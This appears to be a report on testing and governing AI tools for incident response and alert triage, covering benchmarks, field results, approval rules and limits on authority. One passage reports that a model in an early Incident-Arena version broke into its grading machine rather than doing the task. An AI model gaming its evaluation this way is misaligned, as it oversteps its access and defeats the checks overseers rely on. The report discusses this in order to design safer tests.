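An agent in Incident-Arena knows that there is an incident and can spend a full hour on it. On-call engineers often have neither advantage. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a system that keeps breaking. Each run lasts a nominal 90 minutes and injects about 60 faults in the first hour, at an increasing rate, with about six active at a time. Many of the faults come from changes to code or configuration that looked reasonable and passed basic checks. The testers call the agent every two minutes, give it the accumulated alerts and stop it after 110 seconds. The agent has to work out which alerts belong together.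 Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it works before then.

For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for grouping its alerts correctly, another third for also naming the exact service and component responsible, and the last third for also repairing it. The score is the average over all faults, out of 100. The best of ten methods, which combined an alert-grouping program with one model call per round, scored 41.3, but it handled at most two of about 60 faults in any run. Nearly all of its points came from grouping and diagnosis. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A scripted runbook with no AI model scored 33.5, second among the methods, when the agents used one of the two models tested, and it outscored every agent when they used the other.

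New damage counts for less here than in Incident-Arena. Attempting one of three forbidden operations, such as deleting the whole environment, halves the score for the run, but no agent tried one. Changes to services unrelated to the fault go into a separate risk figure and do not affect the score. Tian and colleagues also compared the number of failed or slow user requests with the number in a run where no agent acted. The effect ranged from 23% fewer degraded requests to 50% more, so some agents left users worse off than no agent would have. Because the main score does not reflect this, anyone using these results to choose a tool would do well to check the request figures first.

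The agents found it harder to choose a remedy than to locate the fault. One agent took 46 actions over three runs, with one run on each application, and 44 of those actions were on services whose faults were never repaired. In another run, a different agent, the coding tool Claude Code, identified a service with a bad software version. It then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected before it rolled back the release, too late to count.

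Tian and colleagues compare their results with those from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that presents one incident at a time on a live system. The best agents in that benchmark diagnosed up to 72.6% of incidents and mitigated up to 78.5%. The gap between the two sets of results probably exaggerates the effect of overlapping faults, because Tian and colleagues set severe time limits and used two cheap models, neither of them the most capable available. When they gave one agent only five faults and left each in place until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. With ten it repaired 18%, and in the full test under 1%. The shorter runs also differed from the full test in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the load. A team that handles one incident a week can give more weight to the single-incident scores, although they don't show how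 an agent would perform on the team's worst nights, when it has several incidents.

### Field evidence from Meta

Benchmarks do not show whether AI tools shorten real incidents. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest field report so far, describes a diagnostic tool at Meta that has supported several thousand incidents. An alert starts the tool, which retrieves a checklist written by the engineers who own the service and looks up similar past incidents. One agent plans the investigation and sends others to gather evidence for competing explanations. The tool can draw possible explanations from past incidents, but it accepts only current data as support for them. It does not count a failed query as evidence for or against an explanation. The tool cannot make changes, so responders choose and carry out the mitigation.

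Among investigations with a reviewed outcome, Diviner found the exact cause in 45% and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause most often for infrastructure, hardware and network faults (55%) and least often for faults from product experiments (25%). It took a median of 7 minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis.

Two comparisons use the time from detection to mitigation. In a fixed population of several thousand incidents, the median time for assisted incidents was about one third of the median for unassisted ones. In a separate analysis, assisted incidents took about 52% less time (95% interval 45.7 to 57.9%) for onboarded teams, whose experts had written checklists and diagnostic steps for the tool. Without that preparation, the reduction was between zero and 10%.

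These comparisons are observational, because Meta did not randomly assign which incidents got help. Ghosh and colleagues name differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing and monitoring as possible explanations. Incident mix alone could produce a large gap. Suppose the tool has no effect, and some incidents take 20 minutes because they only require undoing a change, while others take 200 because they require repairing data. If the quick incidents make up 80% of assisted incidents and 40% of unassisted ones, the averages are 56 and 128 minutes, and the tool appears to cut the time by 56%. Meta's median times differ more than tenfold between kinds of cause. The comparisons could also understate the tool's benefit, if responders use it mainly when they are stuck.

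Onboarding makes the comparison more impressive but also harder to interpret. When experts write down how they diagnose a service, they help their colleagues even without Diviner, and a team that finds time to do this may be well run in other ways. The narrow interval doesn't account for these biases because it covers only chance variation between incidents, and more data would narrow it without reducing them.

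A rough check suggests that the tool did not cause the whole reduction. If only the 60% of incidents in which it gave a useful direction got faster, each would have to be about 87% shorter to bring the average down by 52%. That seems too large, because mitigation time also includes coordination and recovery, which Diviner does not do. The check is only a rough indication, because the scored incidents are a different population from the onboarded ones and a tool can help without finding the cause. I expect a real saving, but one smaller than 52%. Meta could measure the saving by offering the tool in a random half of comparable incidents, which would test responders and the tool together.

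Ghosh and colleagues ran a controlled test of Diviner on its own, giving the same past incidents to a Claude model with and without the tool. Diviner raised the average score for finding the exact cause by 11 points, with an interval of 3 to 20, and halved the running time. This result does not depend on who chose to use the tool, and other organisations can copy the method.

### Replaying past incidents

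In a replay, a team gives the tool the evidence responders had at the start of a past incident and compares its answer with the cause they eventually established. The test needs few resources, puts no live system at risk and uses the kinds of faults the team encounters.

The team first picks about 30 incidents, with each type in roughly the proportion in which it occurs, and includes some with several causes. It adds a few false alarms, which ORCA-bench also includes, and leaves out incidents whose cause nobody established. It also leaves out any incident used to write the tool's instructions, because success on those shows only that the instructions fit the cases they came from. Before anyone runs the tool, an engineer writes down the cause of each remaining incident and what would count as a useful partial answer.

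Next the team has to remove the answer from everything the tool can read. Deleting the incident review is not enough.

| Source | How it reveals the cause | What to give the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Incident review and ticket | They state the cause | The text of the first alert |
| Chat from the incident | Responders name the cause partway through | Nothing written after the start time |
| Code history | The fix describes the fault | The history up to the first alert |
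| Runbooks and wiki | Someone may have added a page afterwards | The versions in use that day |
| The tool's record of past incidents | It may hold a summary of this one | A copy from before the incident, without later corrections |
| The internet and the model's training data | The company may have published its review | No web access, and unpublished incidents where possible |

Bluesky's outage would now make a poor test because Calabro's review is public and the tool may have been trained on it. To find other incidents with this problem, the team can give the tool only the date and the name of the service, then ask what caused the incident. If it answers correctly, the team has to exclude that incident from the test.

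The answers to a test should be on a machine the tool cannot reach, since telling it not to look may not be enough. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 broke into the computer that graded it instead of completing the task. Fu and colleagues blame their own set-up, which left out the criteria for submitting an answer.

The tool also needs data from the time of the incident. Live monitoring may have deleted it since, and a query today would return today's configuration. Ghosh and colleagues therefore replay saved responses from the monitoring tools where they have them. A team without saved responses can start saving them now and run the test in a few months. Even a careful replay leaves out slow queries, missing permissions and data that nobody kept, so the tool will probably do somewhat worse in a real incident.

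Two engineers who know the service then score each answer separately, without knowing which tool or version produced it. They should give separate scores for the exact cause, for useful direction and for whether the evidence supports the claims, because a tool that guesses the cause correctly once may not do so again. A language model can score answers faster, but its scores need checking against people's. When Fu and colleagues had models look for cheating in the same 2,272 transcripts, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68% and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15%. The team should also note when each answer arrived, because a correct diagnosis after 25 minutes doesn't help if the responders found the cause in 10. The comparison should include an existing script too, given how well the runbook did in SRE-Marathon.

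Saved data can test diagnosis but not repair, because the data doesn't change in response to the tool's actions. To test repair, the team needs a copy of the system in which it can recreate the fault. It also needs Incident-Arena's checks under traffic and after a restart. Before testing the tool, the team should confirm that the known fix passes those checks and that doing nothing fails them.

### One success and every success

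Language models vary from run to run, so the same tool can solve an incident one day and fail on an identical one the next. A demonstration shows that the tool can succeed, but a responder who depends on it needs to know how often it will. If a tool succeeds 90% of the time on some kind of fault, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Fu and colleagues made this calculation for each task and averaged the results over the 20 tasks.

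| Model | One attempt succeeds | Three of three succeed | Five of five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 41% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 17% | 10% |

Astra succeeds five times out of five 33% of the time. If it had a 59% chance on every task, that figure would be only 7%. It is higher because Astra's successes are concentrated in certain tasks. It solved three tasks in all 15 attempts and four tasks in none. This helps a team, which can give the tool the kinds of incident it always solves and keep the rest. A tool that succeeded on a random half of its attempts at every task would be much harder to use, because nobody could predict which attempts would succeed.

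The team therefore needs to run the tool several times on each incident in the replay, say five, starting fresh each time. Repeated attempts show how consistent the tool is on one incident but reveal little about how it will do on the next, so the team also needs to test it on different incidents. Even 15 successes in 15 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 18%. To show that the tool is wrong in fewer than 12% of cases, the level at which diagnosis became worth handing over in the payments example, the team would need about 24 different incidents with no errors, or about 40 with one error. The team has to start the count again whenever the supplier changes the model.

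## Deciding which actions a tool may take without approval

A tool that passes every replay of one kind of incident can handle that kind, but the team still has to decide whether the tool may do so on the live service with nobody checking. What a tool is permitted to do often doesn't match its ability. Meta's Diviner can diagnose incidents but cannot change anything, while a much weaker tool that runs under an administrator's account can delete whatever the administrator can.

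*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on running online services and distinguishes ability from permission. It records each system's capability, its authority (the most it did in testing without a new human decision) and the strength of the evidence for it. Of the 22 audited systems that use language models, 14 only gave advice, six chose their own queries but changed nothing, and two acted alone within limits. None carried out actions that a person had approved one by one.

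The evidence for Nissist and STRATUS is weak. Nissist carries out the steps in troubleshooting guides that its software supports and passes the rest to engineers. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS, which can undo its own repairs, has only benchmark results. The only system in the survey with measured results from live use is Narya, which predates language-model agents. It predicts failures and chooses from a small fixed set of preventive actions on virtual machines, and its operators compared outcomes over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues think its evidence is strong because its range of actions is so narrow. They also find that the evidence is weaker for tools with more authority, since testing a tool that acts on live systems exposes customers to its mistakes. The survey covers published research, so some companies may have gone further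 without reporting it.

### Grades of authority

Designers usually distinguish about five grades. The table applies them to the outage at the online shop, where payments failed after a release.

| Grade | What the tool may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search logs and the release history | Draw conclusions and take every action |
| Recommend | Propose undoing the release | Decide, then undo it themselves |
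| Act after approval | Prepare the command, show its target and run it once someone agrees | Check the command and approve or reject it |
| Act and report | Undo the release and tell the incident commander at once | Watch the result and reverse it if necessary |
| Act alone within limits | Restart a payment server whenever it fails a fixed test | Set the limits in advance and review exceptions |

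Other schemes divide the grades differently. Zhao and colleagues rank a tool that chooses its own queries above one that only recommends, and their top level covers both of the last two rows. In any scheme, the team should assign a grade to each action rather than to the tool. The same tool might be allowed to restart a server alone and to undo a release after approval, but have no access to payment records. Zhao and colleagues expect tools to gain authority this way, through many narrow permissions.

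Something other than the language model has to enforce the grade, because the model could delete something even if its instructions forbid deletion. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the model never hold passwords or have access to a general command line. Instead, it should send each request to a separate program, which checks the target and the permission before running anything.

### When approval costs more than it saves

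Requiring approval stops some wrong actions, but each approval prolongs the incident. A short calculation shows which effect is larger. Let p be the chance that the tool's action is right, and C the extra harm when a wrong action goes ahead instead of being stopped. Let r be the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch, h the harm the incident does per minute, and t the minutes that approval takes. Assume for now that reviewers pass every right action.

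If the tool acts at once, the expected cost of its mistakes is (1 − p)C. If it waits, the incident does ht of further harm, and the wrong actions that reviewers miss cost (1 − p)(1 − r)C. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)rC < ht.

The left side is the loss that reviewers prevent, and the right side is the harm done while they review. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its wrong actions, the outage costs $500 a minute, and approval takes ten minutes.

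| | C = $50,000 | C = $500,000 | C = $500,000, reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that reviewers prevent, (1 − p)rC | $1,500 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| Harm during the wait, ht | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $2,500 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected cost with approval | $6,000 | $15,000 | $27,500 |

The tool should act at once if a wrong action would cost less than about $167,000, and the team should require approval if it would cost more.

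The team can also use the rule to calculate how reliable the tool has to be. With a 60% catch rate, the tool may act alone on the $50,000 action if it is right more than about 83% of the time, and on the $500,000 action if it is right more than about 98% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to handle 17 different incidents without an error for the $50,000 action and 179 for the $500,000 action, and few teams have that many comparable incidents to replay.

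Supervised use can also provide the evidence, but slowly. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a scheme in which an action may run without approval after a set number of approvals in a row, and any rejection resets the count to zero. A tool that writes documentation would need 202 approvals on average, and a tool that changes business logic would need 965. The count also depends on how well the reviewers check. If they catch 10% of wrong actions, a tool that is wrong 10% of the time is rejected only 1% of the time, so its record makes it look more reliable than it is.

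The rule makes approval look better than it is because it omits two drawbacks. Reviewers sometimes reject a correct action, which prolongs the outage. Checking also takes a responder's attention away from the diagnosis, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats that attention as a limited budget alongside money and risk. A team that can estimate either drawback should add it to the right side of the rule.

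### When reviewers are too hurried to help

The last column of the table describes reviewers who catch only 10% of wrong actions, as may happen when a plausible recommendation arrives during an outage. Their reviews prevent $2,500 of loss, but the delay costs $5,000, so under the rule the tool should act without waiting for approval.

The action is no safer than before. Its expected cost is still $25,000, which is $10,000 more than with reviewers who catch 60%. The rule compares only two options, and both are bad here, so the team should look for a third.

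A team could improve the approval check by catching more wrong actions or by deciding faster. If approval takes ten minutes, reviewers have to catch more than 20% of wrong actions to justify the delay. If they can catch at most 10%, approval has to take less than five minutes. The team has to measure the catch rate in a test with planted errors, because its own impression of how carefully it checks is a poor guide.

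*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that when actions come in large numbers, people audit a sample of actions within firm limits instead of approving each one. It argues that people who approve every action grow complacent and catch less. That is plausible for closing routine alerts, but an audit finds a mistake only after the tool has made it, so it does not suit a single action that could cost $500,000.

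The team could also have the tool start with a small share of the servers. Suppose it undoes the release on 5% of them, waits three minutes and continues only if an automatic test shows that payments have recovered there. If the damage is proportional to the number of servers, a mistake that the test detects costs $25,000. If the test detects 80% of mistakes, the expected cost of wrong actions is $6,000, and the delay on the other servers adds about $1,400. The total of $7,400 is about half the cost of good human review.

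Finally, the team could ban the tool from taking the action and leave it to people. If engineers would take 30 minutes longer without the tool, the delay costs $15,000. The ban is then cheaper than letting the tool act at once if the engineers choose the same kind of wrong action less than 2% of the time.

Banning an action can be right even when taking it would be better on average, because some losses are too severe for smaller gains to offset. A shop that loses all its customer records may have to close, and a thousand slightly shorter outages will not make up for that. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore adds a limit to the calculation. The designer defines a severe loss and sets the largest acceptable chance of one, then rules out every action with a higher chance, whatever its average benefit.

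A simpler rule is in common use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version in which the tool refers the decision to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This is a sensible default when nothing is urgent. But it leaves out the harm done during the wait and the chance that the person will notice a mistake, so it can give the decision to someone who has no time to make it. Aviation has faced this problem for decades, in the last minute before two aircraft would collide.

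### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane bound for Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, shortly before they collided. The controller responsible for both planes was working alone in Zurich, at two workstations, and was busy with a delayed Airbus. The visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision was off for maintenance.

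Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how it works. A computer on each aircraft queries the transponders of others nearby and calculates the time until they are closest. At that altitude, it warns the crew of traffic at 48 seconds and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at 35 seconds. The two computers coordinate so one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. Pilots should respond within five seconds, without asking a controller.

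Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

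Either instruction could have prevented the collision. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, found that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have averted it if TCAS had not reacted. The controller could not know that TCAS had reacted, because it did not send its advisories to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported theirs by radio 23 seconds after receiving it, but another call drowned out part of the message and he missed it.

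The crews also had different rules. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator trained its pilots to follow the advisory. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had issued training guidance in 1997 instructing pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but according to BFU other ICAO documents left the choice to the pilot.

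ICAO approved clearer procedures for 2003. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. According to ICAO, stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS.

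The approval rule gives the same answer, with some adjustment to its terms. In a collision, the whole loss comes at the end of the 35 seconds rather than building up by the minute, so approval that takes longer is equivalent to doing nothing. The controller's catch rate would also have been close to zero. BFU calculated that his screen could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after the advisory. TCAS chooses from a few vertical manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft, so it is likely to be right.

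The rule treats p as a fixed property of the tool, but the collision shows that p can also depend on what people do. The advisory to descend was right only if the other crew climbed. A tool and a person can each take a reasonable action and together cause harm. For example, if two data centres lose contact with each other and either could serve all the customers alone, the tool might shut down one while an engineer shuts down the other, leaving customers without service.

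Only one party should be able to change a given part of the system at a time. STRATUS guarantees that a failed repair will not leave the service worse off, but only if nothing else is making changes, every undo restores the earlier state, and each step carries limited risk.

For most incident tools, the better default is that a person's command stops the tool, which then reports what it has already changed. Aviation gives the machine priority, but TCAS chooses from a short list of manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft's computer. A language model that can propose almost any command lacks both of these features. Incident teams can still copy aviation's practice of settling priority before an emergency.

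A written rule does not guarantee obedience. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports on a study of nine million flight hours over Europe in which pilots followed only 38% of advisories. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that ran the study, told FlightGlobal that it could not directly determine whether safety had suffered. A team whose plan depends on someone obeying a tool within seconds should still rehearse that response and record how often people follow the tool.

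### Reversibility and limits on scope

A team can often reduce C by choosing actions it can undo, but the saving depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. Suppose a tool wrongly blocks a supplier's account, and the block costs $1,000 a minute. If an engineer notices after five minutes and needs five more to restore access, the mistake costs $10,000. If nobody notices for more than eight hours, it costs about $500,000, even though restoring access still takes only five minutes.

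Some actions are harder to reverse than they look. A team may be unable to undo a release that has changed the format of stored data. Restarting a server takes a minute but erases the contents of its memory, which may be the only evidence of the incident's cause. Before the team describes an action as reversible, it should undo that action in a test system and time how long this takes.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a new release of a payment service uses more and more memory until the service slows down. Restarting it helps for a while, so a tool that tested only the next minute would report success. The test has to run for longer than the fault takes to return. It also has to be independent of the tool, whose report of success may be wrong, as Incident-Arena showed. If the test fails, the system should undo the action without waiting for the tool to confirm the failure.

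Limits on scope reduce the damage a tool can do before anyone notices. They can restrict which targets it may change, how many it may change at once and how many attempts it may make. A limit on attempts is necessary because mistakes accumulate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose errors carry over into its later actions, so each unreviewed action becomes riskier as the share of unreviewed actions grows. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the policy with the lowest total cost still reviews about a fifth of actions. If errors did not carry over, it would review none.

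The online shop could set its permissions like this.

| Action | Grade | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a payment server | Act alone within limits | One at a time, at most three an hour, and only while most of the others are healthy |
| Undo a routine release | Act and report | Within 30 minutes of the release, on 5% of servers first, with an automatic stop if payments do not recover |
| Undo a release that fixes a security hole or changes stored data | Act after approval | The commander sees what the undo would reopen or break |
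| Delete queued payments | Banned | The tool's account has no permission to delete |

The release in the earlier example also fixed a security hole, so the incident commander still has to approve rolling it back. If the tool can't determine whether a rollback needs approval, it should request approval.

### Who answers for an automatic action

The aviation rule transfers responsibility as well as control. When an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory, the controller may not alter the manoeuvre and "ceases to be responsible" for keeping the aircraft apart from the other aircraft affected. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they are back on their clearance or have accepted a new one.

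The person who set a tool's limits, not the on-call engineer, should be accountable for any action the tool took before anyone could see or stop it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording who made each extension of those limits. When an action needs approval, the approver is accountable for checking it, provided they had enough time and information to do so. If a manager knows that hurried reviewers catch 10% of wrong actions and still requires their approval, the reviewers take the blame for a check that leaves most of the risk in place.

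The employer is responsible for the conditions in which people and tools work. BFU, the German air accident investigator, listed as one cause of the Ueberlingen collision that the Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, had for years tolerated a single controller working at night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management.

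People can take charge after an automatic action only if they know it has happened. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, recommended that the collision-avoidance system TCAS send its advisories to controllers automatically, because pilots' radio reports can arrive late or not at all. Likewise, the system that runs an incident tool's commands should automatically notify the incident commander of each action, giving the target, the evidence, the permission used and how to undo it.

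Before a team raises a tool's authority, Zhao and colleagues would have it answer six questions:

- Which systems and time periods support each of the tool's claims?
- Which functions can the tool call?
- Which of those functions change something?
- How does the tool express uncertainty or decline to act?
- What confirms recovery, and what triggers an undo?
- Which kind of test supports the authority requested?

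The last answer no longer holds when the tool, its permissions or the service changes, so Zhao and colleagues treat a promotion as temporary. If unsupported actions become more frequent, or the coverage of the monitoring data changes, the tool goes back to observing live incidents without acting until new tests support promoting it again.

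## Choosing which alerts a tool may close and which reach a person

Closing an alert can let a real attack continue, because people rarely look at a closed alert again. This risk is easy to overlook because closing an alert changes nothing on the live system. A triage tool that closes alerts is acting without approval, perhaps thousands of times a day.

Triage is probably the task teams most often hand to AI tools, because they cannot read every alert themselves. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes a company network where six rules in one security product raised 15,060 alerts in a week. Most alerts in such a queue are harmless. Often the rule worked as intended but matched legitimate activity, such as an employee's mail program logging in several times within a few minutes.

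### Why rare attacks make triage hard

A triage tool's sensitivity is the share of real events that it escalates to a person, and its specificity is the share of harmless alerts that it closes. Analysts also care how many of the alerts they receive are real, and that depends on how common real events are. If a fraction b of all alerts is real, then with sensitivity s and specificity c,

share of escalated alerts that are real = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

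Suppose a security team receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and its analysts spend 15 minutes on each escalated alert. The tool's sensitivity is 95%.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated per day | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless alerts escalated per day | 99.9 | 499.5 |
| Total reaching people | about 109 | about 509 |
| Share of these that are real | 9% | 2% |
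| Analysts' work per day | 27 hours | 127 hours |
| Real events missed | one every two days | one every two days |

The queue would need four analysts at 99% specificity and 16 at 95%. Even at 99%, the tool sends people more than ten false alarms for each real event. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

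Real attacks may be rarer than in the example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies the alerts at a working security operations centre. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of the daily alerts in that study could be linked to true attacks. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the alerts the better tool escalates would come from real attacks.

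A team can usually make a tool more sensitive by letting it escalate on weaker evidence, but this lowers its specificity. Suppose sensitivity rises from 95% to 99% while specificity drops from 99% to 95%. The tool then misses a real event once every ten days instead of once every two, but analysts together work 100 more hours a day, or about 250 hours for each extra event found.

It may be easier to combine alerts before triage. If the 10,000 alerts came from 1,000 separate cases, 10 of them real, a tool with the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would escalate about 19 cases a day, and half of them would be real. Risk-based alerting does roughly this by adding up weak signals about one person or machine and raising an alert only when the total passes a threshold. One centre reported that its true positive rate rose from 7% to 33% after it adopted this method, though Ndichu and colleagues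 found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial products.

In a simulated company, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested how the way alerts are generated affects triage. A language model kept 37% of the attacks when the alerts came from a simple scoring system and 67%, with no more false alarms, when they came from better-tuned rules and a graph that linked related people, devices and programs.

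### Auditing the closed alerts

Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find out what a tool misses. In the example with 99% specificity, the tool closes about 9,890 alerts a day, of which on average 0.5 are real, so a sample of 100 has about a 0.5% chance of containing a missed event. A team that checked 100 a day would find one about every 200 days, and by then the tool would have missed about 100 real events. The checks would also take 25 hours of staff time a day, almost as much as the escalated alerts take.

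A clean audit is weak evidence that the tool closes only the alerts it should. If the tool closed every alert it received, including all ten real ones, an audit of 100 closed alerts would still find no mistakes nine times in ten.

The team therefore has to plant test cases whose correct answers it knows. If the tool escalates all 59 of 59 different planted attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the tool escalates more than 95% of attacks of that kind. Ndichu and colleagues report that filters in live use typically have to miss fewer than 2% of real threats. To show that with the same confidence, a team would need 149 planted attacks without a miss.

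To test the tool, someone has to re-enact an attack on a test machine and leave realistic traces. If they only inserted a fake alert in the queue, a tool that searches for related activity would find none and might close the alert for that reason. The attacks should include types that nobody used to tune the system. Canale's full system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of the others.

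Random audits are still useful for checking the tool's reasons, because a tool that invents an explanation to close a harmless alert may dismiss a real incident the same way. The team can also target audits at the closures most likely to be wrong, and recent research on AI agents suggests which ones those are.

### Where agents' investigations fail

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues introduced ALERT-BENCH, a triage benchmark, in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026). They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working security monitoring system. An agent starts with one alert and chooses its own searches. It can look up related alerts, follow a user or network address, count alerts over time and look for unusual patterns. Then it closes or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

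The researchers compared five common ways of organising an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model ran up to three searches and then decided. This method did best but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. In the worst, the model wrote questions to check its verdict, answered them, and then revised the verdict. This method closed 70.2% of the attack alerts and processed more than six times as much text as the simplest.

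Most of the agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Across all five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so these closures were no safer than closing alerts at random. They are a good place for a team to start when auditing closed alerts.

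Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one approach, the agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, mostly without looking up anything new. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though an analyst could still correct a wrong escalation but might never see a wrong closure.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another receives the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third makes the decision, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It made about twice as many searches before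 closing an alert as before escalating one.

The debate between agents may matter less than these scores suggest. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. The other agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. The gain in sensitivity more likely came from how the first agent collects evidence, including its instruction to record an empty search as a gap. Tuning may also have contributed, because the researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions on other alerts from the same attack.

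Triage is also easier on this benchmark than in practice. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script written with hindsight to escalate every alert from those two rules and close the rest would have beaten AIDA, missing 2.2% of attack alerts and raising no false alarms. AIDA missed all three alerts from a scan for open services and one of the two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. It caught 19 of 20 alerts from a second recorded attack, but that recording belongs to the same family of data.

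Another simple method beat a model on data from that family. *CT0* (2026) compared a security model with a ranking of alert groups by number of alerts, when analysts could review about a quarter of the groups. The ranking kept 42.4% of the groups that contained attacks. The model kept 6.0%, far fewer than random selection would. The model saw only the type of alert and a rough count, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can search.

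Missing an alert also doesn't always mean missing the attack. All 225 attack alerts in the main test belong to one campaign, and an analyst who saw a few of them could have found the rest. Canale therefore counts an attack as lost only if no alert about it reaches a person. By that measure, a language model that triaged every alert in his simulation still lost between 31% and 44% of the attacks the system had detected.

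### Live operations and old datasets

AIDA's specificity on the benchmark was about 98.8%, and 95% of the alerts it escalated were real. In the example with 10 real alerts among 10,000, a tool with the same error rates would send analysts about 127 alerts a day, of which 8% would be real. The percentage is lower because attacks are 180 times as common among the benchmark's alerts as among the example's.

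Ndichu and colleagues found that about two thirds of studies on filtering alerts use datasets published in 2017 and 2018. The datasets record network traffic, roughly a fifth of it from attacks, but their labels do not show what an analyst would have decided. Attacks and normal traffic may also look different now.

Of the 87 studies in the survey, 65 use public benchmarks, 13 rely on limited or simulated data, and nine have evidence from live operations. Six of those nine are peer-reviewed tests of a tool, and four of the nine share at least one author with the survey. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment.

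Narrower tools have had encouraging results on live data. DeepCASE groups alerts by the events that preceded them, so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. According to the survey, it cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Roelofs (2024) reports that a model combining several weak signals found all 592 attacks at a company with more than 50,000 employees, with two false alarms. These figures cover only identified attacks, since nobody can count the ones that both the tool and the analysts missed.

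None of the nine live studies tested a language model that closes alerts on its own. In the two that involved language models, analysts used the models as assistants. A team that lets a language model close alerts therefore has to produce most of the evidence itself, by replaying its own alerts in the order they arrived.

### When the team's own criteria change

Even a good test on a team's own alerts goes out of date. An address that analysts always escalated becomes harmless once the firewall blocks it, and a new program may behave like one that used to signal an intruder. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) try to keep a tool current by having a language model write triage instructions from analysts' recent decisions. The system tests each version on 100 past alerts and accepts only those that escalate every alert the analysts escalated. It then picks the accepted version with the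 fewest false alarms. If no version qualifies, the system sends every alert to a person.

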